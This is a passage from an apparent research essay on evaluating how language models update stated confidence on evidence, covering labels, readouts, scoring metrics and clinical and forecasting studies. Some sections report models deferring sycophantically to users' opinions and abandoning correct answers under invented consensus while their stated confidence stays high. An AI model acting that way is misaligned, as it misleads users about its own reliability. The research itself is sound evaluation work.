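Ignored evidence is also hard to detect with β. If a model gave half of the bulletins their correct weight and ignored the rest at random, its β would still be 1. In EDB-Bio, 68% of the updates by Ibis0 without reasoning were exactly zero, so its β of 0.89 describes only the other 32%. Many of the zeros may be correct, since 88% of the results shown for drug claims were inconclusive. But a researcher who excluded zero shifts from a set of counterfactual pairs would discard the pairs where the model failed to respond to the edit.

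The team made half of the claims true, although only about 9% of the original drug measurements were significant. A model that expected most such claims to fail would be sensible in a laboratory but would score badly on the benchmark. Balancing the claims affects the Brier score more than β, because it changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratios. The mix of false claims does change those ratios. Disabling a gene speeds up growth in 2.7% of the original measurements but in about 15% of the false claims about gene dependency. Evidence that disabling a gene speeds up growth therefore deserves more weight in the benchmark than in ordinary research.

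The evidence consists of structured records with fields such as the p-value and the number of cells. A β measured on these records may not apply to journal articles or forum posts. The team also did not edit any source's reliability or date, though they suggest using the same approach to study missing methodological detail and conflicts of interest.

### Outcome-based weights for kinds of source

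Such edits are hard to add because an edited record has no real outcome. If a researcher changes the number of patients in a real report from 1,200 to 60, the report describes a trial that never took place. If she made such changes at random and kept the original outcomes, the number of patients would no longer predict the outcome, and a model trained on these records would learn to ignore that number. With invented sources, she can generate the outcomes too, making the 90% bulletin right nine times in ten. For ordinary sources, she has to compare outcomes between groups of real studies and apply the difference to her edited pairs.

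Suppose 85% of findings from large trials hold up in later research, and 60% of findings from small ones. If both kinds of trial test equally plausible claims, changing a large trial to a small one should lower a model's confidence in the finding by 5.8 decibans. This figure can be used as a label, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 7.9 decibans if there are 200 findings of each kind.

The assumption of equal plausibility is the weak point, because researchers may use small trials for more speculative ideas. The difference in success rates would then partly reflect how plausible the claims were to begin with. Comparing only claims that seemed equally likely beforehand would help, as Igoe and colleagues compared only updates that began at similar confidence.

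A failed replication doesn't prove that a finding was false, either. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates the chance that a finding with a given p-value replicates, meaning that a second study of the same size gets a significant result in the same direction. If a real effect is just large enough to reach significance on average, a second study of that size succeeds only about half the time. Suppose 45% of a group of findings replicate, in studies that would detect a real effect 60% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 2.5% of the time. Then about 74% of the findings are real. Results from large replications need less of this correction, so they make better labels.

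Drug development already provides enough outcomes. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) studied 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. Programmes with human genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first phase of clinical trials to a launched drug. For evidence from a catalogue of inherited disorders, the figure was 3.7. If 10% of programmes without genetic evidence succeed, these ratios correspond to about 5.0 and 7.2 decibans, so a model's confidence should fall by roughly 2 decibans when evidence from the catalogue is replaced with genetic evidence in general.

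Success rose with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene, but not significantly with the size of the genetic effect or the year it was discovered. Changing the date on this kind of evidence may therefore warrant almost no shift in a model's confidence, as one would expect for facts that don't go out of date.

Ratios of success rates have to be converted to odds ratios before they can serve as labels, and the conversion depends on the base rate. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* reports odds ratios of approval for each category of genetic evidence, from 37,377 combinations of target and disease, so its results don't need converting. Approval is an imperfect measure of truth, since a company can abandon a drug for commercial reasons even if the biology was right.

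A fair label should use only evidence that was available before the outcome. Minikel and colleagues note that most of the genetic support in their data emerged retrospectively, and researchers might study a target more closely because a drug aimed at it succeeded. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for inherited disorders caused by a single gene.

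Forecasting questions already have the right order, because the news comes before the event. The questions that Yuan and colleagues took from Metaculus have known outcomes, so a researcher could calculate β from them directly, without treating the crowd's forecast as correct. Grouping the news items by type of outlet would then give a separate slope for each type, though 1,613 pairs would be too few for many groups.

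## Labels from the model's own probabilities and success rates

A researcher can take labels from the model she is testing, as well as from outside sources such as error rates, human raters and later outcomes. She can ask the model how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, then use those two probabilities to calculate how far its confidence should move. Or she can count how often it answers correctly with each version of the evidence. Both methods take little effort, and the first doesn't need an answer key. But two models can get different labels for the same pair.

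### The shift that a model's likelihoods imply

For the two tarvex trials, the researcher asks the questions below, each in a new conversation, and gets these answers:

| Question | 1,200 patients | 60 patients |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that tarvex lowers blood pressure? | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| If it does, how likely is a trial of this size to report a fall? | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| If it doesn't, how likely is a trial of this size to report a fall? | 0.10 | 0.15 |
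| This trial reported a fall. How likely is it that tarvex lowers blood pressure? | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model's own likelihood ratios are 8 for the large trial and 4 for the small one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should be 0.92 after the large trial and 0.86 after the small one, which is 3.0 decibans lower. It gives 0.90 both times, so its confidence isn't coherent with its other probabilities. The researcher needs only the two middle rows to label the pair, because the starting confidence cancels.

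She uses new conversations because a model that could see its earlier answers might calculate its last answer from them. She would then learn that it can apply Bayes' rule to numbers, but not whether it weighs reports that way when it reads them.

These labels are very sensitive to small likelihoods. If the model had answered 0.05 instead of 0.10 for the large trial, the implied fall would double to 6.0 decibans. If it had answered 0, the likelihood ratio would be infinite and the pair would have no usable label. This happens often. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats psychology experiments with language models, and in one experiment 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. A model with an infinite ratio counts as coherent whenever it reports certainty, so a high coherence score on such items means little.

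### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured coherence from token probabilities instead of stated numbers. One of their items gives a model the words "My favourite author is" and compares the probabilities of two continuations, William Shakespeare and Jane Austen. The evidence is a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers." For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they calculate

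expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's expected and observed updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and earlier conversation. The expected update is the weight that the model's own likelihoods give to the evidence, and the observed update is the change in its log-odds. Separate instances of the model produced the starting probabilities, the likelihoods and the final probabilities.

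The coefficient was positive for every model tested. It was 0.477 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.743 for the 14.8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. It correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count, so larger models tended to be more coherent. The models had only been pre-trained, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and all are much smaller than current frontier models.

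Every model also updated less than its own likelihoods implied. Plotting observed updates against expected ones should give a gradient of 1, but the gradients the team lists range from 0.295 to 0.482, so a model moved only about 3 to 5 decibans for every 10 expected. The team doesn't know why, but points out that the evidence sentences were much less probable than the options, and that the gradient was lower for less probable evidence.

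Noise in the likelihoods may explain part of the shortfall. The probability of an exact sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and random variation in the expected updates flattens the gradient. For the largest Qwen model, if all the scatter came from this noise, the true gradient would be 0.482/0.743², or 0.87 (assuming an ordinary least-squares line). The model would still move too little, but by much less than half. For the smallest GPT-2, the same correction gives 1.54, so that model might even move too far.

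The correlation coefficient can't show whether updates are the right size, since a model that always moved exactly a tenth as far as its likelihoods implied would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues show that the average squared difference between expected and observed updates can also mislead. If a model gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability, both updates are zero, so it gets a perfect score without responding to anything. Researchers should therefore report the correlation and the gradient together.

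### Stated probabilities in BASIL

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, applied the same idea to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. They asked models to judge how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a behaviour was socially acceptable. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, they asked for five percentages:

- the probability of X
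- the probability of E
- the probability of X given E
- the probability of E given X
- the probability of E given that X is false

They calculated the coherent answer to the third question from the first, fourth and fifth, and measured how far each model's actual answer was from it. The typical gap (the root mean square) ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B.

They then repeated the third question with an opinion added, from a named person ("Emma believes that...") or from the user ("I believe that..."). Replacing Emma with "I" is a conclusion-preserving edit, because only the source of the opinion changes. If the team used natural logarithms, the edit raised Llama 3.2 3B's confidence in the user's view by 2.7 decibans and GPT-4o mini's by 0.3.

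These figures are observed shifts, and BASIL doesn't provide a good label to compare them with. Its questions about likelihood never mention the opinion, so the coherent answer is the same whether the opinion comes from Emma, the user or nobody. This treats every opinion as no evidence at all, even though a user who took part in a negotiation may well know how it will end. To label the edit properly, a researcher would also ask how likely this user would be to hold the opinion if X were true and if X were false.

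A smaller gap doesn't always mean better reasoning, either. When GPT-4o mini's confidence was too low, judged by its own probabilities, adding the user's opinion reduced the gap by 10 points because agreeing with the user raised its confidence. Adding the user's opinion increased the gap by 10 points when the model's confidence was already too high.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Atwell and colleagues also asked the models how many times out of ten they would predict X, and with that wording GPT-4o mini's gap rose from 20 points to 42. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that incoherence in Qwen3.8-27B differed in size and direction between two readouts, and concluded that incoherence is partly a property of the readout. A label from the model's likelihoods should therefore come with a record of how the researcher obtained those likelihoods.

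### Coherent and wrong

A model's probabilities can be coherent even if it gives a rumour as much weight as a trial. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.60 that tarvex works. It assigns both a trial and a forum rumour an 80% chance of reporting a fall if the drug works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The true chances are 80% and 4% for the trial, and 60% and 40% for the rumour.

| | Trial | Rumour | Fall in decibans |
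|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by the model's likelihoods | 6.0 decibans | 6.0 decibans | 0 |
| Confidence the model gives | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Weight by the true likelihoods | 13.0 decibans | 1.8 decibans | 11.2 |
| Confidence it should give | 0.97 | 0.69 | 11.2 |

The model's confidence follows exactly from its own likelihoods, so it passes any test of coherence. But its confidence should have fallen by 11.2 decibans when the rumour replaced the trial, and it didn't fall. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that such a test concerns the model's subjective beliefs, "whether correct or incorrect".

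Coherence labels are more useful for finding the cause of a failure. If a model gives 0.86 for both sources but states the true likelihoods when asked, the error is in how it combines them. If it states equal likelihoods, the likelihoods themselves are wrong. Training it to combine probabilities might help in the first case but could do nothing in the second.

Frontier models are now coherent enough for this distinction to matter. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models on questions with exact answers, some of them about sources with track records. It asked each model for the probability of a claim and, in separate requests, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. Suppose a model thinks a source is 70% likely to be careful, and gives a claim a 90% probability if the source is careful and 60% if it is careless. Its direct answer should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6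 = 0.81, or 81%.

| Model | Average gap between direct and calculated answers | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 decibans | 1.5 decibans |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.5 decibans | 1.7 decibans |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.1 decibans | 3.2 decibans |

All three were further from the truth than from their own calculated answers. Some of that error may be excusable, because many items describe probabilities only in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably read in more than one way.

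Incoherence is still a useful warning sign, because within every model, larger gaps between the two answers tended to go with larger errors. Gemini's direct answer was off by 1.8 decibans on average when its two answers nearly agreed, and by 7.3 when they differed by more than 2.2. This is partly arithmetic, since two different answers can't both be right.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate lasting incoherence from noise. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average gap, and rewording the questions changed their gaps by similar amounts. After correcting for this noise, he estimated a typical lasting gap of 1.2 decibans for Gemini and 0.5 for GLM, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A researcher who elicits likelihoods in a single wording can't tell lasting incoherence from noise, so she should average the likelihoods over several wordings before using them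 as a label.

### Success rate as a label

Another way to get a label from the model is to measure its success rate. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, show a model the same question with different sets of evidence. They sample ten answers per version and grade them against the known answer, and the success rate is the share that are correct. They compare this rate with the model's estimate, before it answers, of whether its answer will be right. They take this confidence from the probability that the model's first word is a code for "answer now" rather than one for "seek more information".

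They require two things of this confidence:

- **Calibration:** among all versions that receive a confidence of c, the average success rate is c.
- **Evidence sensitivity:** between two versions of the same question, confidence changes by as much as the success rate does.

Their training method, SuffiCE, adjusts the model so that its confidence matches the success rates. It uses a strictly proper scoring rule, so the target is still the true rate, even though ten samples give only a rough estimate of it.

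### Calibrated overall but blind to the evidence

Calibration doesn't guarantee evidence sensitivity. Suppose a hard question and an easy one each come with partial or full evidence:

| | Hard, partial | Hard, full | Easy, partial | Easy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Confidence of model A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Confidence of model B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

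Model A is perfectly calibrated. On average, it succeeds 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.30 and 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.70. But it has only learned which question is harder, and its confidence doesn't change with the evidence. Model B is always 10 points too confident, but its confidence rises by exactly as much as its success rate when it sees the evidence.

Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of any such confidence splits into two parts that correspond to these failures. Let c be the confidence and p the success rate for one version of a question, and let c̄ and p̄ be their averages over the question's m versions. For any two versions, let δ be the change in confidence minus the change in success. Then

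average of (c − p)² = average of (c̄ − p̄)² + average of (Σδ² ÷ 2m²)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of versions, and questions with more versions count for more. The first term on the right is the between-problem error, which measures how wrong the model is about each question overall. The second is the within-problem error, which measures how badly its confidence follows changes in the evidence.

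This holds because the average square of the errors c − p on a single question equals the square of their average plus their variance. The variance equals half the average squared difference between two of the errors, and that difference is δ.

Model A has a between-problem error of 0 and a within-problem error of 0.04. For Model B, these errors are 0.01 and 0. Adjusting A's overall confidence cannot reduce its within-problem error, because a constant confidence explains none of the variation in success. A researcher who looks only at a calibration curve would choose A, although only B responds to evidence.

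### What SuffiCE changed

The team tested four models on two sets of medical diagnoses and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. The table gives the results on MuSiQue for Qwen3.8-27B. The Brier score measures overall error, and the last two columns compare changes in confidence with changes in success between versions of the same question.

| Confidence | Brier score | Correlation between the changes | Average gap between the changes |
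|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.182 | 0.274 | 35 points |
| Untrained, rescaled to fit success rates | 0.123 | 0.423 | 34 points |
| SuffiCE | 0.092 | 0.717 | 24 points |

Rescaling removed about a third of the overall error but barely reduced the gap between the changes. SuffiCE did much better on the correlation, although an average gap of 24 points is still large. Judging from the team's estimate of the noise in ten samples, sampling noise could account for at most about half of that gap.

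One MuSiQue question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The reader has to find the religion (Islam), then the convert (Ali), then the arbitrator (Abu Musa Ashaari). On questions of this type, giving the untrained model the first two facts without the third raised its confidence to 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. With SuffiCE, the confidence was 0.16.

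It was less precise in a case about a newborn with a bowel disorder. Adding an X-ray to the patient's history raised Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers from two in ten to four in ten, but its trained confidence rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. When a biopsy settled the diagnosis, all ten answers were correct and confidence rose to 0.97. The difference between two and four correct answers could easily be chance, so this case doesn't show that the model missed a real improvement.

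One part of the error can also shrink while the other grows. The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on one medical dataset, where it succeeded about half the time, and tested it on the other, where it succeeded about 80% of the time. The correlation between changes rose from 0.247 to 0.316, but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 because the model's confidence was now too low overall.

Success rates also depend on the model. On the same MuSiQue test questions, Qwen3.5-4B was right 25% of the time and Kimi K2.6 43%, so a label measured on one would be wrong for the other.

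### Why success can't label a source's reliability

In the SuffiCE experiments, the versions contain different facts, and the model usually fails without the right ones. When the versions differ in a source's reliability instead, both contain the same answer. A model asked whether tarvex lowers blood pressure may say yes every time, whether it has read the trial or the rumour. If yes is correct, its success rate is 100% in both cases, so the label is zero even though the rumour is much weaker evidence.

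If the model gives its top answer each time, its success rate can't change between the two versions in any pair where that answer stays the same, because it is right both times or wrong both times.

Sampling varied answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model says yes in 90% of samples after the trial and in 70% after the rumour. If yes is correct, its success rates are 90% and 70%. Measuring its confidence by repeated sampling gives the same numbers, so a researcher who did that would be comparing the observed shift with itself. If no is correct, the success rates are 10% and 30%, and the label would require the model to be more confident of answering correctly after the rumour than after the trial.

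On the SciQ pairs built by Kim and colleagues, Gemini-1.5-Flash's accuracy fell by 1 point and its stated confidence by 16 when the source became less credible. If success rate is the label, the model overreacted by 15 points, although a fall of 16 might be about right for an anonymous post. Training a model to match success rates on such pairs would teach it to ignore who the source is.

Success rates become informative again if sources are sometimes wrong. A researcher could write one group of questions in which a source described as 90% accurate names the right answer nine times in ten, and another in which a 60% source is right six times in ten. A model that knows nothing else and follows its source will succeed on 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, a difference of 7.8 decibans. This difference is a label for the two groups, and the researcher can then apply it to separate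 counterfactual pairs. If the sources are invented, the label only recovers the error rates the researcher chose. If they are real journals and forums, the method requires questions whose answers are already known, as labels from outcomes do.

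## Measuring the observed shift and scoring it against the label

A label of 7.8 decibans for the bridge pair is useful only if the researcher can also measure how far the model's confidence moved. She needs the model's confidence in the same claim after each bulletin, and a score that compares the difference with the label. The four common readouts of confidence can give different shifts for the same pair.

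### Four readouts

| Readout | How the researcher obtains it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | She asks for the probability that the bridge is open | The confidence a user would see |
| Token probability | She reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word | How strongly the model favours one answer at that point in its output |
| Repeated sampling | She asks "Is the bridge open?" many times and counts the answers | How consistently the model gives the same answer |
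| Internal probe | She trains a simple predictor on the model's hidden states | How much information about the answer the hidden states contain |

Stated numbers work with any model, but rounding can hide a shift. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models place their confidence in one of ten classes, each 0.1 wide. For a model starting at 0.95, the two bridge bulletins warrant confidences of 0.994 and 0.966, which would both fall in the top class.

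Token probabilities avoid this rounding, but they are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues corrected for this with a constant chosen on 1,000 separate questions. On yes-or-no questions, such a correction changes the size of the shifts but not their order. Token probabilities also become uninformative if the model reasons before it answers. Once it has written "so the bridge is open", it will give "yes" a probability near 1, whichever bulletin it read.

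Repeated sampling can miss the shift in confidence. A model that always gives its most probable answer will answer yes every time after either bulletin, because both make yes more probable than no. Even if the model answers yes in proportion to its confidence, at 0.994 and 0.966, ten samples of each version would produce twenty yeses about two times in three.

A probe needs access to the model's internals and examples with known answers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, models play repeated games against an opponent whose strategy they have to infer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict facts such as the opponent's type from the hidden states at the last word of the prompt. Because a probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading the model's inference, they also trained the same kind of predictor directly on the information in the prompt. This second predictor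 did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of that inference.

### Where the readouts disagree

In the game study, the probes were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs on four of the five hidden facts tested. The exception was a secret word, for which the team had to use a cruder kind of probe.

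The study also compared internal and stated shifts with the correct ones. When the opponent is one of two types with known strategies, the weight of each move can be calculated. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, seeing A is worth 3.0 decibans in favour of the first type. In early rounds, the internal shifts followed these weights better than the stated ones did. But the correlation between the internal shifts and the correct ones fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the simplest games and by turn 3 in the other two. The same pair may therefore give different results early and late in a long conversation.

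A probe can also find information that the model hardly uses. When the researchers pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction in the simplest games, the model's play moved toward the target strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Kumaran and colleagues found a clearer link between confidence and behaviour. Strengthening an internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B made it decline to answer less often, and weakening the signal made it decline more often. In all four models, stated confidence and token probability each helped to predict when the model would decline, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. They concluded that both measures only partly reflect a richer internal representation.

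I take this to mean that none of the four readouts is the model's real confidence. When stated confidence falls after weaker evidence and sampled confidence rises, as happened in some of the SciQ results, neither change has to be a measurement error. The researcher should choose the readout that matches the use. If people will read the model's percentages, she should score the stated number. A second readout can then show whether the failure is limited to what the model states.

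### Learned facts and hearsay

Jhang made the most extensive measurements of shifts in stated confidence, comparing sentences that the model "learned" with sentences that "someone said". Each scene is a photo caption, and the model states its confidence in separate calls before and after the sentence is added.

The main measure is half the difference between the model's confidence after the strengthening sentence and after the weakening one. The starting confidence cancels, so the measure depends on only two calls. These are the results for six of the 15 configurations:

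| Model | Movement when learned (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Wrong-way shifts, learned | Wrong-way shifts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

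The two configurations without a statistically significant reduction for hearsay were gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B. The latter moved 0.6 points further for hearsay.

Besides the reduction, the last two columns show that more of the shifts changed direction. A discount for an unreliable source would not explain this, because it would only shrink each shift towards zero. For example, one caption describes two college football players, and the weakening sentence claims that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its confidence in the hypothesis from 80% to 0% when it "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it. Ignoring such an implausible report would be sensible, but would leave the model's confidence near 80%.

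The average also hides differences between models. For OLMo-2, nearly all the reduction came from strengthening sentences, which raised its confidence by 14.4 points when learned and 4.7 when reported. Its response to weakening sentences didn't change. For GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the reduction came from weakening sentences. Its response to them shrank from 24.7 points to 16.5, while its response to strengthening sentences shrank only from 25.9 to 23.3. A researcher should therefore report shifts for strengthening and weakening sentences separately.

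Not every wrong-way shift is a mistake by the model. On a few items, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved against the label, which suggests that the label was wrong. People who checked the weakening sentences in the original dataset judged about 9% of them to be strengthening. Many other reversals were small. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 77% of them were 10 points or less, and repeated calls with the same prompt differed by nearly 10 points in the models that Jhang ran locally.

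Those two local models also gave the same number before and after 16% to 29% of the added sentences. For the five configurations that ran through agent software, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 7% to 15%. Rounding may explain some of this.

### Asking for five estimates instead of one

Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95% between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. A model that already states 100% can't move up, so Jhang also tried asking each model for five estimates with weights and averaging them accordingly. This cut the share of extreme values from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2 and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

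Movement in the annotated direction fell from 20.0 points to 6.3 for OLMo-2 and from 18.6 to 10.7 for Qwen3-8B. It fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol and didn't measurably change for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Far fewer sentences left the local models' confidence unchanged, but many of the new shifts were in the wrong direction. For Qwen3-8B, the share of strengthening sentences that lowered confidence rose from 14% to 34%.

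Averaging causes part of the loss. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further than the weighted average, which moved further than a simple average of the five.

Without graded labels, we cannot tell whether smaller shifts are an improvement. If the model had been overreacting, using five estimates might have corrected that, or it might have weakened the model's response to everything. A test set with both labelled pairs and zero-shift controls could distinguish these cases. If a method halves the shifts on both, it has only weakened the model's response overall.

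The spread of the five estimates may reflect how much evidence the model acts as if it has, which a single probability can't show. In the five configurations that ran through agent software, the spread narrowed by 10% to 18% after a learned sentence and stayed 6% to 11% wider after the same sentence as hearsay, which is the right pattern for a less reliable source. But the changes were under two points, Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results, and the two local models didn't show them.

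### Stable confidence in a changing answer

Subtracting a model's confidence in one answer from its confidence in a different answer doesn't measure a shift, as the TrustSwap example showed. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about 2,000 computer-generated images, such as diagrams of gears and stacked blocks. Each model gave an answer and its confidence, then answered again after seeing three replies from other models, three invented replies that all gave the same contradictory answer, or no replies.

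The answers changed often, but average confidence never moved by more than 0.079. When the invented replies agreed on a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Luna switched away from correct answers 61 percentage points more often than with no replies. Its average confidence across all items in that condition rose from 0.917 to 0.951.

This is bad for users, because they can't tell from the stated confidence that the model has just reversed itself. But it doesn't show that the model's confidence in any particular claim stayed the same. Suppose the model is 0.917 confident in answer A, then switches to B with a confidence of 0.951. Its confidence in A is now at most 0.049, so it has fallen by at least 23 decibans, although the stated numbers differ by only about 3 percentage points.

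The averages for two of the ten models are also unreliable. Many responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer reached the length limit before the confidence line, so their averages cover only about half and three-quarters of the items, respectively.

The condition without replies is worth copying because it measures how often a model changes its answer when asked again with nothing new to read. In this condition, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its correct answers, and Claude Opus 5 abandoned none. A researcher who counts flips should therefore subtract the number that occur when she repeats the same prompt.

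### Six scores

Once the researcher has an observed shift and a label for each pair, she can score a model in several ways. Suppose the labels for five pairs are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 decibans. Model P always moves half as far as it should. Model Q moves 6 decibans every time. Model R moves 7, −1, 11, 3 and 10 decibans.

| Score | What it measures | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Share of shifts with the right sign | 100% | 100% | 80% |
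| Order | Share of comparisons in which the larger label has the larger shift | 100% | 0% (all tied) | 60% |
| Mean signed error | Average of observed minus warranted shift, in decibans | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | Change in observed shift per deciban of warranted shift | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | How closely the points follow a straight line | 1 | Undefined | 0.32 |
| Tolerance | Share of shifts within 2 decibans of the label | 40% | 60% | 20% |

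Each score misses a difference that another one shows. P and Q have the same score for direction, P and R the same slope, and Q and R the same mean signed error. Q has the best tolerance score, although it ignores the strength of the evidence. To guard against this, the researcher can report how well a model like Q would do on her labels, and give the tested model credit only for doing better.

The slopes in the table come from a line with an intercept. Forcing the line through zero changes Q's slope to 0.82, which looks like a slight underreaction and hides the real problem. The intercept of 6 implies that Q would move by 6 decibans even when the edit warrants no shift, which control pairs test directly.

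The width of the tolerance band should depend on the label. When the label is a range, as it is for the journal and the forum post, that range can be the band. For a label from human raters, she can use the label's confidence interval as the band.

Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% cause the same problem here as in human ratings. The researcher should choose a rule for replacing them before looking at the results, and report how often she applied it. The choice of rule affects the mean and the slope much more than the direction, the order or the median shift.

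### Nearly perfect order, uneven shifts

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a model revises its estimate of the risk that an intensive-care patient will need a breathing machine within 24 hours. They took 4,545 points in real patients' records and kept everything up to that point fixed, including the model's previous estimate. They then added signs that the patient's breathing was getting worse or better, at three strengths. For their main model, Qwen3-8B, the average changes were:

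| Strength of the new evidence | Rise in risk, worsening (points) | Fall in risk, improving (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 |

The revisions grew with the strength of the evidence in 99.93% of the worsening cases and 97.58% of the improving ones, so the model would get a nearly perfect score for order. It also passed the controls, where neutral additions changed nothing and redundant ones moved the estimate by 0.7 points on average.

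Despite the good order, the model did not forecast well. Given the actual records, it ranked a patient who would soon need the machine above one who wouldn't only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model also responded much more to bad news than to good. How serious this is depends on the scale. If the model starts at 0.50, the two changes for strong evidence are 13.0 decibans up and 4.9 down. If it starts at 0.30, they are 8.5 up and 9.6 down, and the imbalance disappears.

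Zeng and Zhang tried to allow for this by dividing each change by the room available, so that a rise from 0.30 is a fraction of 0.70 and a fall is a fraction of 0.30. After this correction, the model responded slightly more to good news than to bad news when the news was subtle, but still responded more to bad news when it was moderate or strong. The correction also introduces a bias. A reasoner who moves exactly 10 decibans each way from 0.30 uses 73% of the room above and 86% of the room below, so it would seem to overreact to good news. Above 0.50, the bias reverses.

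The asymmetry is probably real, though. For strong evidence, it was largest among patients with the lowest previous risk estimates, where the correction should have made the model seem to favour good news.

Even a real asymmetry might be justified. For example, a drop in blood oxygen could be stronger evidence that a patient will need a breathing machine than an equal rise would be evidence that they won't. Settling this requires a separate label for each edit, which a researcher could estimate from how often patients with such readings went on to need the machine.

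The study gives another reason to hide the model's first answer when measuring the second half of a pair. When Zeng and Zhang changed only the previous estimate in the prompt, from 10% to 90%, the model's new estimate rose by 26 points.

### Two slopes with opposite meanings

I will call the slope in the table of scores the response slope, because it shows how observed shifts respond to warranted ones. The β from the section on outcomes measures the reverse, which is how much of each observed shift the outcomes justified. If a model always moves 10 decibans when the evidence warrants 5, its response slope is 2 and its β is 0.5.

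A response slope below 1 therefore means the model moves too little, while a β below 1 means it moves too far. The slopes below 1 in the later rounds of *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* are response slopes, so they show underreaction.

If a model's shifts are perfectly regular, each slope is 1 divided by the other. With random variation, the slopes of ordinary regression lines fitted in both directions instead multiply to the square of the correlation. If the response slope is 1 and the correlation is 0.7, the slope in the other direction is only 0.49. The same model would seem to move by the right amount on one measure and about twice as far as it should on the other.

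The reason is the flattening effect of noise described earlier. Noise in the observed shifts flattens β, while noise in the labels flattens the response slope. Suppose the true labels in a test set have a standard deviation of 3 decibans, and each label is estimated from five raters, giving the estimate a standard error of 0.94. A perfect model would have a response slope of about 0.91.

Measuring the shifts twice removes most of the bias in β. The researcher groups the pairs by their shift in one set of calls, then measures each group's average shift in a second set. Suppose the noise varies as much as the real shifts do. A group that averaged 10 decibans in the first set will average about 5 in the second, because about half of the first average was noise. If the outcomes justify a shift of 5, β is 0.5 when calculated from the first average and about 1 when calculated from the second.

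### How many pairs a study needs

Jhang asked some questions twice with exactly the same prompt. The two stated probabilities differed by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2 and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These differences are enough to estimate the minimum number of pairs a study needs.

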